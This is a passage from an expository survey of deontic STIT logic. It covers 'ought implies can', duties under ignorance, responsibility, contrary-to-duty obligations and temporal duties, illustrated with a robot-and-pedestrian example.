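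For everyday modelling, the weak deliberative ought seems good enough. As with deliberative stit, one can write proofs with the simpler operator and then remove duties that cannot be violated from the results.

### Which reading commits one to which

*The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* uses *labelled sequent calculi* to compare the readings. Each line of a proof, called a sequent, has statements about worlds on the left, such as y ≈i z, and formulas with labels on the right, such as y: φ ("φ is true at y"). The sequent means that if everything on the left holds, at least one formula on the right is true. The rules correspond to the truth clauses and the frame conditions. A proof search works backward from the formula, in effect trying to describe a model in which it is false. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the formula is proved. If an attempt can go no further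 and has reached no contradiction, the worlds described so far can be completed into a countermodel.

Take the ability formula, ⊗ip → ◇[i]p, in a logic with D2 and D3:

1. Suppose that it is false at a world x, so that ⊗ip is true there and ◇[i]p is false.
2. By D2, some world y is ideal from x, so p is true at y.
3. By D3, y belongs to the same moment as x. Since ◇[i]p is false, [i]p is false at y.
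4. So the action containing y also contains a world z where p is false.

Nothing forces p to be true at z, so the search fails and leaves a countermodel in which an ideal world and a bad one belong to the same action. With D5, we can choose y in step 2 so that every world in its action is ideal. Then p is also true at z, which is a contradiction, and the ability formula is proved.

The conference paper left automating such searches to future work. *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (Lyon, 2021) gave the first algorithms for deontic stit logics.

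The paper then ranks the readings by the conditions each one needs. Logical possibility needs D2, and actual possibility needs D2 and D3. Ability, ability and opportunity, and control all need D3 and D5, so this ranking cannot separate them. The extra demands of the last two have already gone into the definitions of the deliberative oughts. By treating each reading as an axiom, van Berkel obtains a finer order:

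- Control implies ability and opportunity.
- Ability and opportunity implies both ability and opportunity separately.
- Ability implies actual possibility, which implies logical possibility.
- Opportunity implies actual possibility and violability.
- Violability and refrainability imply each other.
- "Ought to be possible" and "ought to be able" neither imply nor follow from any other reading.

The last item corrects the earlier paper, in which "ought to be able" implied "ought to be possible". That implication relied on the further assumption that if φ ought to be and φ implies ψ, then ψ ought to be.

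Anyone who accepts a reading of "ought implies can" is committed to everything it implies, which both works call the *endorsement principle*. It follows that anyone who rejects one reading must also reject every reading that implies it. E. J. Lemmon rejected the logical possibility reading because he believed in moral dilemmas, in which someone both ought and ought not to do the same thing. He would therefore have to reject the ability and control readings as well, since both imply logical possibility.

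This argument depends on how duties combine. Suppose R has promised to be at one hospital at noon and also promised not to be there, because another hospital needs it then. It can keep either promise but not both. In a model with ideal worlds, every ideal world fulfils all of R's duties, so a dilemma would leave no ideal worlds, which D2 forbids. In the 2023 logic, both duties can be on the list without a duty to fulfil them together, and R is able to fulfil each. The thesis therefore weakens logical possibility to ⊗iφ → ¬⊗i(p ∧ ¬p), which forbids a duty to bring about a contradiction but allows R's dilemma. Someone who believes in dilemmas can thus accept that ought implies ability, as long as two duties need not imply a duty to do both.

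### How much control a duty requires

The control reading comes from Stocker's report of a common view, that we act freely only if we can do an act and "are able not to do it". Van Berkel notes that the last phrase is ambiguous. If it requires that R be able to guarantee the opposite result, ◇[R]¬*safe*, R has no duty to keep H safe. If it requires only that R be able to avoid guaranteeing the result, ◇[R]¬[R]*safe*, the control reading becomes equivalent to ability and opportunity. R may then have the duty, since swerving is a way of not guaranteeing safety. Stocker was writing about doing or not doing an act, which fits the second interpretation at least as well.

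On the first interpretation, R escapes the duty only because H might save itself by standing still. If H were certain to step into the new path, swerving would guarantee a collision, so R would have full control and could have the duty again. Oddly, drivers would then owe less to pedestrians who have some chance of avoiding them. The thesis also makes the more general objection that requiring control rules out duties where an agent can contribute to a good result without deciding it alone, as in teamwork.

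A defender of control could reply that R's real duty is to brake. Control allows this duty because R can guarantee that it brakes and can guarantee that it does not, and braking keeps H safe anyway. But the thesis proposes a limited rule for deriving one duty from another: if φ ought to be, it is settled that φ implies ψ, and ψ is not itself settled, then ψ ought to be too. In the street, it is settled that if R brakes, nobody will be hit. By this rule, a duty to brake implies a duty to keep H safe, and since control forbids the second duty, R cannot have the first. To keep the duty to brake, a defender of control has to reject even this limited rule and accept that R may be obliged to brake without being obliged to bring about the safety that braking guarantees.

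## Duties of an agent that lacks knowledge

Duties derived from value functions or ideal worlds do not take into account what the agent knows. This is a problem when an agent has a best action but cannot tell which one it is. For example, a person choosing from a face-down deck can pick the queen of diamonds, but she does not know which card it is. Telling her that she ought to pick the queen does not help her, and blaming her for picking another card seems unfair.

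### Three bets on a hidden coin

Horty illustrated the problem with three puzzles, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) retell in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*. Bob puts a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it from Ann. Ann can then bet on heads, bet on tails or decline to bet. Her winnings in euros are the values of the histories:

| | Correct bet | Wrong bet | No bet |
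|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Puzzle 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Puzzle 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Let mH be the moment after Bob has put the coin heads up, and mT the moment after he has put it tails up. Bob has already chosen by then, so the dominance ought favours whichever action has the highest payoff at the actual moment.

In Puzzle 1, the only optimal action at mH is to bet on heads, and at mT it is to bet on tails. Ann cannot tell the two moments apart, but she ought to gamble at both, so she *knows* that she ought to gamble. This is hard to accept, since declining guarantees her 5 and gambling may leave her with nothing.

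In Puzzle 2, Ann seems to have a duty to decline, because declining pays as much as a correct bet and carries no risk. But at mH, betting on heads and declining both yield 10, so both are optimal and she has no such duty. The same is true at mT.

In Puzzle 3, Ann ought to win at both moments, and she knows this. But she has no way of knowingly winning, so she cannot use this duty to decide what to do.

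Robots face the same problem. Suppose H moves first, hidden behind a parked van, and a second later R has to brake or swerve without having seen what H did. If H stayed put, braking and swerving are both worth 8 under the values of Case 2, so R has no duty to brake. When H and R moved at the same time, H's two options were states, and dominance required R to brake. Moving H's choice one second earlier removes that duty, even though R knows no more than before.

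### Knowledge before and after choosing

The modeller represents each agent i's ignorance by a relation ~i that links the pairs m/h that i cannot distinguish. Kiφ ("i knows that φ") is true at m/h if φ is true at every pair that ~i links to m/h. Since ~i is an equivalence relation, Ki obeys S5.

The modeller must then decide whether Ann can distinguish her own actions. Before she chooses, she cannot rule out any of the six combinations of coin and action. After she chooses, while the coin is still hidden, the combinations fall into three groups of two, according to whether she bets on heads (at mH or mT), bets on tails, or declines. Economists call the first kind of knowledge *ex ante* and the second *ex interim*. If the relation has these three groups, KAφ expresses what Ann knows after choosing. KA□φ expresses what she knew before, because it requires φ to be true on every history through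 each moment she cannot rule out.

Horty and Pacuit used the coarser relation, which led to a puzzle about ability. A friend who has seen the coin is able to win in a sense in which Ann is not, but neither K◇[i]*win* nor ◇K[i]*win* captures this difference. The first is true of both, since at either moment some available action wins. The second is false of both, since on the coarser relation neither can distinguish her own actions.

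### Labelling actions by type

To fix this, Horty and Pacuit label each action with its type, such as "bet on heads". The same type can have different results at different moments. They then define a new operator, [i kstit]. The formula [i kstit]φ is true at m/h if, at every moment that i cannot distinguish from m, the action of the type that i performs at m/h guarantees φ.

Epistemic ability is expressed as ◇[i kstit]φ, which means that agent i has an available action type that i knows guarantees φ. At mH, the friend has the epistemic ability to win, because mH is the only moment she considers possible and "bet on heads" wins there. Ann lacks this ability because she considers two moments possible, and each type of bet loses at one of them.

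Horty later based duties on types as well. In Puzzle 2, Ann's three types have these values:

| Type of action | At mH | At mT |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 10 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 10 |
| Decline | 10 | 10 |

Declining is at least as good as either bet at both moments, and better than each bet at one moment. If we rank types across all the moments Ann cannot rule out, declining is the only optimal type, so she ought to decline. This ranking uses moments where Horty's original definition used states.

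This repair requires that the knowledge relation hold between whole moments and that indistinguishable moments offer the same types. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018) object to both conditions in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*. Under the first, Ann's ordinary knowledge operator can never express that she knows which bet she is placing. The second is awkward for a proof system because the language has no names for types. In their 2019 paper, they add that stating the second condition would take infinitely many axioms, and that nobody had found a finite set even for a language that names the types.

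*Doing without action types* shows that a model without types can simulate this account of ability by linking two pairs only if the agent could not distinguish them beforehand and performs the same type of action at both. This produces Ann's three smaller groups. [i kstit]φ then becomes Ki[i]φ, "i knowingly sees to it that φ", at least for formulas φ that do not mention knowledge. Epistemic ability becomes ◇Ki[i]φ, which is true of the friend and false of Ann, as intended.

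Whoever constructs the finer relation must still make a judgement about types, by deciding which action at mT feels to Ann like betting on heads at mH. For a robot this judgement is easy, because its commands already have names. An engineer can label the commands, use the labels to construct the relation, and then give the prover a model without the labels.

### Objective and subjective oughts

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca keep Horty's dominance ought, which they call the *objective* ought, and add a *subjective* ought, written ⊙Sφ. They place two conditions on the knowledge relation:

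- *Own action*: if i cannot distinguish m/h from some other pair, then i cannot distinguish it from that pair on any other history in the same action either. The matching axiom is Kiφ → [i]φ.
- *Uniform possibility*: if two moments are indistinguishable, every history through one has an indistinguishable counterpart through the other. The matching axiom is ◇Kiφ → Ki◇φ.

The subjective ought then follows in three steps:

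1. The *epistemic cluster* of an action K at a moment m′ is the set of histories through m′ that i cannot distinguish from performing K. At mT, the cluster of Ann's bet on heads at mH is her bet on heads at mT.
2. One action subjectively dominates another if its clusters do at least as well in every state at every moment that i cannot rule out, and better somewhere.
3. ⊙Sφ is true if φ holds throughout all the clusters of every action that no other action subjectively dominates.

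In Puzzle 2, the clusters have the same values as in the table of types, and the two repairs give the same result. Declining subjectively dominates both bets, so Ann subjectively ought to decline and knows that she ought to.

In Puzzle 1, betting on heads yields 10 or 0, betting on tails yields 0 or 10, and declining yields 5 either way. No option dominates another, so Ann has no subjective duty to gamble, though she still knows that she objectively ought to. The 2019 paper mistakenly lists declining among the subjectively optimal actions in Puzzle 3. By the paper's own definition, betting on heads dominates declining there, because the bet yields 10 or 0 and declining yields 0 either way. Ann therefore subjectively ought to gamble, but she has no subjective duty to bet on a particular side or to win. This seems right, since betting can't leave her worse off than declining.

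In the van example, the definition also restores R's duty to brake in Case 2. Swerving is worth 8 if H has stayed and 0 if H has stepped aside, while braking is worth 8 either way, so braking subjectively dominates. In Case 1, swerving is worth 10 or 0, so neither action dominates and R again has no duty to brake. The subjective ought corrects for ignorance but, like the objective ought, is insensitive to the size of a disaster.

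An agent can always knowingly fulfil its subjective duties; that is, ⊙Sφ → ◇Kiφ is valid. If φ is a subjective duty, it holds throughout the clusters of any subjectively optimal action. These clusters contain everything the agent considers possible while performing the action, so an agent that performs it knows φ. The same is not always true of objective duties, as Puzzle 3 shows.

Neither the objective nor the subjective ought implies the other, but if the agent has finitely many actions, one never requires φ while the other requires ¬φ. If an objectively optimal action is not subjectively optimal, some subjectively optimal action does at least as well at every moment the agent considers possible, including the actual one, so that second action is objectively optimal too. At least one action is therefore optimal in both senses. If the two oughts conflicted, that action would have to guarantee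 both φ and ¬φ, which is impossible.

### Acting on beliefs

Ann may have some idea of how Bob likes to place coins. In their 2021 logic, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen represent such beliefs as probabilities. An agent fully believes φ if φ has probability 1 given what the agent knows. The logic uses conditional probability as a basic notion because the usual definition divides by the probability of the new information, and is therefore undefined when an agent learns something to which it had given probability 0.

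The *doxastic*, or belief-based, ought applies the expected-value rule to these probabilities. An agent doxastically ought to see to whatever holds throughout the clusters of all the actions with the highest expected value.

Let p be Ann's probability that the coin is heads up. In Puzzle 1, betting on heads is worth 10p, betting on tails is worth 10(1 − p), and declining is worth 5. If p is ½, all three options are worth the same and she has no duty to gamble. If p is any other value, one of the bets is worth more than 5 and she ought to gamble. In Puzzle 2, she ought to decline unless she is certain which side is up.

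Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's own example comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly for anyone who has eaten recently. The patient has eaten, but the chart contains a mistake and the anaesthetist does not find out. She gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies. They assign these values:

| | Patient has fasted | Patient has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| She gives the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 |
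| She withholds it | 0 | 0 |

She objectively ought to have withheld it, but subjectively she had no duty either way, because neither action dominates the other. If her probability that the patient had fasted was above ½, she doxastically ought to have given it, which is a reason to excuse her. But under these values, a death is only as bad as a successful preparation is good. If the death has a value of −1000, her probability must be above 1000/1001, and a chart known to contain occasional errors might not justify that much confidence.

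The definition uses the probabilities that the agent has *after* choosing, so an agent's own action can count as evidence about facts that are already fixed. Suppose giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 if the patient has fasted and withholding it is worth 1, while both are worth 0 if the patient has eaten. Giving it is never worse and sometimes better, so she subjectively ought to give it. Now suppose the probability that the patient has fasted is 0.1 given that she gives it and 0.9 given that she withholds it. Giving it then has an expected value of 0.2 and withholding it 0.9, so she doxastically ought to withhold it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use a case with this structure to show that the two oughts can conflict. Some philosophers would accept the result, as in Newcomb's problem. For R, it seems safer to require that the probabilities for H's hidden position be the same whichever action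 R takes.

### Knowledge, intention and blame

Criminal courts usually consider a defendant's state of mind, or *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"). Killing someone on purpose is worse than killing them through recklessness. Broersen analysed these modes of guilt in stit logic in 2011 and used them to derive three categories of responsibility, which Ramírez Abarca (2023) adopts in *Logics of Responsibility*. Someone is *causally* responsible for a result if they are its material author, *informationally* responsible if they also act knowingly, and *motivationally* responsible if they act knowingly and intentionally.

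*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) expresses each category as a formula, with an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions. Iiφ means that i intends φ.

| i's responsibility for φ | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ |
| Informational | Ki[i]φ ∧ ◇Ki[i]¬φ | φ ∧ Ki¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇Ki[i]¬φ |
| Motivational | the formula above, and Ii[i]φ | the formula above, and Ii¬[i]¬φ |

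In the original street example, H and R move simultaneously at m1, and R knows its own action. On h4, R swerves and hits H. R does not guarantee the collision, so it has no active responsibility for it. But it could have prevented the collision by braking, it knew that swerving would not prevent it, and it could have prevented it knowingly. R is therefore passively responsible, both causally and informationally. This fills a gap in plain stit, where R drives into H but does not see to it that anyone is hit.

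On h3, R makes the same swerve and H happens to stay put. There is no collision, so R is not responsible for one. Philosophers call this *moral luck*, where two agents behave identically but only the one with the bad outcome is blamed. In these formulas luck affects only the passive forms, because the active forms depend on what the action guarantees, which is the same on h3 and h4. A modeller who wants to judge the risk instead of the outcome can replace "someone will be hit" with ¬[R]*safe*, "R does not guarantee that nobody will be hit". R is then actively responsible on both histories.

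Ramírez Abarca combines the three categories with the two oughts to decide how much blame a failure deserves. Failing a duty that is both objective and subjective deserves the most blame, followed by failing a purely subjective duty, then a purely objective one. Within each level, acting knowingly increases the blame, and acting intentionally increases it further.

Suppose R swerves behind the van in Case 2. If H has stepped aside, R breaks both an objective and a subjective duty. If H has stayed put, R breaks only a subjective duty, and nobody is hurt. R is still to blame when nobody is hurt, but less so. The ranking therefore preserves some moral luck. Someone who thinks luck should not affect blame would have to ignore the objective ought.

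The formulas are lenient, as Ramírez Abarca acknowledges, because each requires that the agent could have guaranteed the opposite outcome. If the road is icy and even braking leaves a small chance of a collision, R is not responsible for the collision in any of the six senses, however recklessly it drives. Under the same requirement, R can get credit only for braking when it brakes on h1, not for H's safety, much as the control reading of "ought implies can" ruled out a duty to keep H safe.

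The treatment of intention is cruder. Each intention is a set of m/h pairs on which the agent would fulfil it, and any two of an agent's intentions must overlap to be consistent. Iiφ is true if φ holds throughout one of these sets. Suppose R intends to swerve. Wherever it swerves, it fails to guarantee H's safety, so it also counts as intending not to guarantee H's safety. In general, an agent counts as intending everything that follows from fulfilling its intentions. Many ethicists and lawyers distinguish what someone aims at from the side effects they merely foresee, but the formula for motivational responsibility cannot make this distinction.

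### Proof systems

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's 2019 axioms are sound, and they are complete for *bi-valued* models, which assign each history one value for the objective ought and another for the subjective ought. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen acknowledge that the second value function has no philosophical basis and that they use it to prove completeness.

In a model with one value function, the objective and subjective oughts never require opposite results. The 2019 axioms cannot prove this, because they also hold in bi-valued models, where the two oughts can conflict. The system is therefore incomplete for models with one value function, which are the ones its designers had in mind. It is complete for them if the language contains only the subjective ought.

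The 2023 logic of responsibility adds the missing principle, ⊙Sφ → ¬⊙¬φ, as an axiom. Ramírez Abarca proved the enlarged system sound but left its completeness and decidability as open problems. Without the extra axiom, the system is complete for bi-valued models. The 2021 logic with beliefs is sound, complete and decidable for models with three separate value functions. A prover that uses any of these systems may fail to prove some formulas that are valid when all the oughts share one set of values.

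### Idealised knowers

In all of these logics, an agent knows every theorem, and if it knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it also knows ψ. It therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property called *logical omniscience*. Suppose R's traffic code and sensor readings imply that swerving is forbidden, but the shortest proof has a million steps. In these logics, R knows immediately that swerving is forbidden. A real robot might not find the proof in time, and if it swerved, the formulas would wrongly classify the swerve as a knowing violation.

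Agents also always know their subjective duties, since ⊙Sφ → Ki□⊙Sφ is an axiom, so they can never use ignorance of those duties as an excuse. Because Ki obeys S5, an agent that does not know something also knows that it does not know it. A robot whose dirty camera shows H as a shadow does not know that it is missing anything, so the modeller has to describe its state as a false belief.

The two conditions on the knowledge relation impose further limits. The own-action condition prevents R from knowing that H is staying put while H is still choosing, even if H is waving R past. Uniform possibility means that R cannot be unsure which actions are available to it. If R's brakes may have failed, the modeller has to describe the action as "send the brake command", which is available whether or not the brakes work.

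The doxastic ought takes an agent's beliefs as given, even if the agent should have checked them. The anaesthetist could perhaps have asked the patient. With the original values and a probability of 0.9 that the patient has fasted, giving the anaesthetic at once has an expected value of 0.8. Asking first, and giving it only if the patient has fasted, has an expected value of 0.9 if the answer is reliable and asking does not itself lower the value. To blame her for not asking, the modeller has to include the earlier moment when she could have asked. These logics can be used to evaluate her duties at that moment, but their languages have no tenses, so they cannot express that she is at fault now for not asking then.

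## Duties that last, lapse or follow a violation

Some duties apply only when someone has broken another duty. For example, a driver who has hit someone ought to stop and call for help. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. The 2006 robot proposal requires robots to perform only permissible actions and to carry out all their obligations. As Bringsjord and colleagues admit, these requirements do not cover situations in which somebody has already done wrong, which even a faultless robot will face because it will work with people who fail in their duties.

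### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed how badly the logics of the time handled such duties. His example is a man whose neighbours need help:

- It ought to be that he goes to help them.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He does not go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Write *g* for "he goes" and *t* for "he tells them". In SDL they lead to a contradiction:

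1. O*g* (first sentence)
2. O(*g* → *t*) (second sentence)
3. ¬*g* → O¬*t* (third sentence)
4. ¬*g* (fourth sentence)
5. O*g* → O*t* (from 2, by axiom K)
6. O*t* (from 1 and 5)
7. O¬*t* (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬*t* (from 6, by axiom D), which contradicts line 7

Everything follows from a contradiction, so a prover given these four premises would certify any action at all as permitted.

Lines 2 and 3 give different logical forms to two similar English sentences. Pasotti (2015), in *Chisholm's Paradox in Action Deontic Logics*, explains the problem with giving them the same form. If the third sentence becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it already follows from O*g*, and nothing implies that the man ought to keep quiet. If the second sentence becomes *g* → O*t*, it follows from the fact that he does not go, as would any other duty conditional on his going. Both changes avoid the contradiction, but each makes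 one of the four sentences redundant.

### What timing can and cannot repair

Standard deontic logic (SDL) does not represent time, so it cannot distinguish an agent's duty to go from a later duty that arises because the agent did not go. More generally, how much adding times helps depends on whether the second duty falls before, after or at the same time as the first.

The easiest case is a duty that arises after a violation. Suppose R ought to brake at m1 and, if it does not, will later have a duty to report the incident. Then ⊗R*brake* and □(¬*brake* → F⊗R*report*) both hold at m1. The two duties hold at different moments, so they depend on different sets of ideal worlds. By the time R ought to report, it can no longer brake at m1, and no duty to do so remains.

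Chisholm's own story is harder, because the man would have to tell his neighbours he is coming before he goes. Suppose R can flash a light at m0 to show H that it will brake at m1. We might want to say that if R will brake, it ought to flash the light, and that if R will not brake, it ought not to. If both conditionals are settled at m0 while R's braking is still open, then on a history where R brakes, R ought to flash the light. But R's duties at a moment are the same on every history through it, so R ought to flash the light on all of them. The same reasoning, starting from a history where R does not brake, shows that R also has a duty on every history not to flash the light. No ideal world could satisfy both duties, so in these logics what R ought to do now cannot depend in this way on what R will freely do later.

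In James Forrester's paradox of the gentle murderer, there is no gap in time between the violation and the duty that follows from it. One ought not to kill, but if one does kill, one ought to kill gently. Killing gently is killing, so SDL implies that a murderer ought to kill. In a harmless version of the paradox using the street example, R ought to brake at m1, but if it swerves, it ought to swerve slowly. If *swerve* → ⊗R*slow* is settled and R can swerve, then R ought to swerve slowly even on the histories where it brakes, which contradicts its duty to brake. Van Berkel accepts that tenses give no uniform solution to contrary-to-duty reasoning and applies his temporal logic only to cases with a gap in time.

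For duties at the same moment, a conditional ought works better. Horty defines one by comparing actions only on the histories where the condition holds. Suppose that whatever H does, braking is worth 8, swerving slowly 4 and swerving fast 0. Given that R swerves, it ought to swerve slowly, because 4 is better than 0. Without the condition, it ought to brake. Even if R does swerve, we cannot conclude that it unconditionally ought to swerve slowly, since braking was available and better. Van Berkel leaves open how such conditional duties would behave in a logic with tenses.

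Paul Bartha argued in 1993 that stit could solve Chisholm's paradox without a conditional operator. In his logic, an agent ought to see to φ if it is settled that failing to do so involves a violation. If an agent has a duty to see to it that if φ then ψ, and φ is true, the agent has a duty to see to ψ only if it cannot prevent φ. The man in Chisholm's story can still go, so the logic avoids the contradiction by not implying that he ought to keep quiet. Pasotti objects that the logic should imply this, since the man is not going and ought not to say that he is.

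Bartha's restriction seems defensible while the man can still go, because advice to keep quiet takes his wrongdoing for granted. Once he has missed the last train, he cannot prevent his absence, and the restriction then requires him to keep quiet. But Pasotti's objection succeeds against Bartha's similar treatment of the gentle murderer, because by the time the killing is beyond the murderer's control, it is too late for him to do it gently.

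### A logic with tenses and duties

TDS, the neutral logic that van Berkel and Lyon published in 2019, was the first temporal deontic stit logic with a sound and complete set of axioms. It combines the relational ought with □, [i], the tenses G and H, and an operator [Ag] for what all the agents together see to. Its ideal worlds meet conditions D1 to D4. One axiom, F◇φ → ¬[Ag]¬Fφ, expresses the condition of no choice between undivided histories. Under this condition, if φ will be possible at some later moment, what everyone is doing now leaves open a history on which φ will be true.

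Suppose R ought to see to it that a parcel arrives by noon (φ). In TDS this duty can end in two ways. It ends once φ is settled, because R can then no longer break it. The formula ⊗Rφ remains true, as it does for anything settled, but the weak deliberative ought becomes false. The duty also ends once R can no longer guarantee φ, because ⊗Rφ implies ◇[R]φ.

A duty can end too early in this second way. If R delays until arriving by noon depends on the traffic, it no longer has a duty to arrive by then, even though it still might do so. A modeller who wants R to keep trying has to add another duty, such as a duty to drive on without delay.

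Even after the duty ends, it remains true that R violated it. If R ought to have hurried and did not, P(⊗R*hurry* ∧ ¬*hurry*) is true at every later moment. A logic without a past tense can instead use a basic sentence meaning "a violation has occurred". Pasotti describes the *no pardon* rule, under which this sentence stays true forever once it becomes true.

### How many values a lifetime of duties needs

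If duties come from fixed values for whole histories instead of from ideal worlds, two values are too few, because agents may eventually have no duties left that they could break. In Van Berkel's example, John and Paul can settle a quarrel only if both try, and each ought to try. If they succeed, each ought later to thank the other, and if they fail, each ought to get help from friends. The histories after a success are worth 4 or 3, and those after a failure are worth 2 or 1. The agents therefore have a better history to aim for after either outcome, and any success is still worth more than any failure.

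If histories can only be worth 0 or 1, even a single agent cannot have a breakable duty now and be sure of another later, whatever it does. Suppose R is alone on the road and ought to brake. For braking to dominate, every history on which R brakes must be at least as good as every history on which it swerves. If any braking history is worth 0, all the swerving histories are worth 0 too. Otherwise, all the braking histories are worth 1. Either way, after one of R's two actions every remaining history has the same value, so R has no more duties that it could break. For two agents with two choices each, van Berkel and Lyon find only three patterns of 0s and 1s that give both agents a breakable duty, and each pattern ends such duties in at least two of the four outcomes.

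The story of John and Paul is therefore consistent in TDS but impossible with two fixed values. A modeller who wants to keep Horty's permanent values needs more than two. Three are enough in R's case, with values of 2 or 1 after braking and 1 or 0 after swerving.

Even the natural numbers provide too few values for histories if R will always have another duty it could break, whether or not it fulfils the present one. Fulfilling the present duty must then leave open histories of at least two different values. Breaking it leaves open only histories with values no higher than the lower of these, so each violation reduces the best value R can still reach. A natural number can decrease only finitely many times, so a robot that kept breaking its duties would eventually have none left to break, contrary to the assumption.

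Using real numbers avoids this. For example, the first duty can be worth ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on. The choice of numbers also affects the logic. Van Berkel conjectured that TDS is complete for models that assign a natural number to each whole history. The conjecture is false, because □G(⊗ip ∧ ◇¬p), "agent i will always have a breakable duty to see to p", is true in some TDS models but in none that use natural numbers this way.

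### Deadlines, debts and legal powers

TDS allows time to be dense or discrete, and in 2023 it was still not known whether it is decidable. Rong and Ding (2025) obtain a decidable logic by making time discrete, in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*. They use interpreted systems, a kind of model from computer science. An interpreted system is a set of histories that each run through stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two histories belong to the same moment at a stage if they have been identical up to then. At each moment, the model marks at least one of an agent's available actions as allowed. Oiφ, "i ought to see to it that φ", is true if every allowed action guarantees φ.

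The logic also has □, [i], an operator for all the agents together and two temporal operators, X ("at the next stage") and U. U(φ, ψ) means that φ is true now or at some later stage, and ψ is true at every stage before that. (The verbal explanation in the paper reverses φ and ψ, but the formal definition and the examples use this order.) Rong and Ding use these operators to express several legal ideas:

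| Idea | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | X repeated once for each tick | a robot must have stopped in two ticks |
| Promise with no date | FOa[a]φ | "I will pay you back some day" |
| Duty that persists | U(q, Oa[a]p) | a borrower owes interest until the loan is repaid |
| Legal power | ◇[a]Xφ | a customer can accept a seller's offer |

In the third row, q means that the borrower repays the loan and p means that the borrower pays the interest. The formula is slightly too strong because U requires q to come true eventually. If the borrower never repays, the formula is false, even though the duty to pay interest never ended. A modeller can correct this by adding "or the borrower will always owe interest".

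Deadlines also need care when meeting them takes more than one step. As before, if R needs two steps to stop, it does not yet have a duty to stop, so ORXX*stopped* is false. The modeller can instead write a separate duty for each tick, one to slow down now and another to brake once R has slowed down.

Duties do not persist by default in either logic. The actions allowed at one moment do not constrain those allowed at the next, so a robot that ought to deliver a parcel may no longer have that duty at the next moment, even if it has not delivered the parcel. Whoever writes the code has to state which duties continue and what ends them.

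The last row of the table comes from Wesley Hohfeld, a legal theorist who distinguished having a right from having the power to change people's rights and duties. For example, a customer who accepts an offer for a phone creates a duty for themselves to pay and a duty for the seller to hand over the phone. The formula needs X because present duties are settled here too, by the axiom Oiφ → □Oiφ.

Rong and Ding acknowledge two weaknesses in this analysis. A power might just as well take effect after two time steps as after one. Also, ◇ expresses what someone can physically do, but a customer locked in a room without a telephone still has the legal power to accept. Under their alternative formula, whenever the agent performs a certain act, a certain legal position follows at the next step. This describes the act's legal effect without requiring that the agent be able to perform it.

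The original formula also counts inevitable outcomes as within an agent's power. If a tax will fall due tomorrow whatever anyone does, every agent guarantees that it will and so has the "power" to make it fall due. Adding ¬□Xφ, as deliberative stit would, removes these false powers.

Rong and Ding prove that their axioms are sound and complete. They also prove that the logic is decidable, using *filtration*, which reduces any model of a formula to a finite structure whose size depends only on the formula. A program can therefore check whether a formula is valid by searching finitely many structures. The same formulas are valid on discrete-time trees with bundles of histories, so Reynolds's formula is not provable from the axioms.

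### Taking on a task one will not do well

Chisholm's man had to decide whether to announce a visit that he could make but would not. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about such choices. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, introduces the dispute with a case from Michael Zimmerman. A man is invited to a former girlfriend's wedding. The best outcome is that he accepts and behaves well, the worst is that he accepts and behaves badly, and declining falls in between. He could easily behave well, but if he accepts, he will in fact behave badly. The question is whether he should accept.

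*Possibilists* think he should, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. *Actualists* deny that he ought to accept, because accepting would in fact lead to the worst outcome. But actualists agree that he ought to both accept and behave well, since doing both would have the best result. They must therefore reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. SDL includes this principle, so it is incompatible with actualism. Lou Goble's 1990 logic drops the principle. In his logic, p ought to be the case if the nearest worlds where p is true are better than the nearest worlds where it is false. The nearest worlds are those most like the actual world, so what he would in fact do affects what he ought to do.

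To apply Horty's theory, Nair draws a tree in which the man first accepts or declines. If he accepts, he later behaves well or badly. If he declines, he chooses between two harmless ways to spend the day.

| First choice | Later choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| accept | behave well | 10 |
| accept | behave badly | −5 |
| decline | read a book | 2 |
| decline | watch television | 2 |

If we compare only the first choices, accepting may lead to 10 or −5, and declining leads to 2. Neither dominates the other, so he has no duty to do either. He does not even have a duty to avoid the combination of accepting and then behaving badly, because accepting is optimal and leaves that possibility open. Nair remarks that this verdict agrees with neither side of the dispute and hardly seems sensible.

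Horty analyzes the case by comparing *strategies*, which specify a choice at each moment the agent may reach. "Accept, then behave well" yields 10, and every other strategy yields less. The man therefore ought to accept and behave well, and so he ought to accept, which is the possibilist answer. Nair reports that Horty saw no obvious way to accommodate actualism. The tree shows what the man can do at the wedding but not what he would do there.

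Probabilities can supply the missing information. Let r be the probability that the man behaves well if he accepts. Accepting then has an expected value of 10r − 5(1 − r) = 15r − 5, which is greater than 2 only if r is more than 7/15. This treats his later conduct as something to predict. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's calculation for learning agents instead assumes the best later choice, so it gives the possibilist answer.

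The dispute has practical consequences for robots. Suppose a hospital offers a robot, R, a delivery whose outcomes have the same values. R is physically able to deliver on time, but its scheduling program will make the delivery late. If the model leaves out the program, both outcomes of accepting are possible, and the best strategy is to accept. If the model includes the program, the history worth 10 is no longer possible. Accepting then leads only to −5, so declining dominates and R ought to decline.

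The second model is clearly better for deciding whether to give R the job, because the patients will get the delivery that the program produces. But in that model R breaks no duty by arriving late, because it could not have been on time, so blaming R for the delay requires the first model.

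## Proving that an action is permitted

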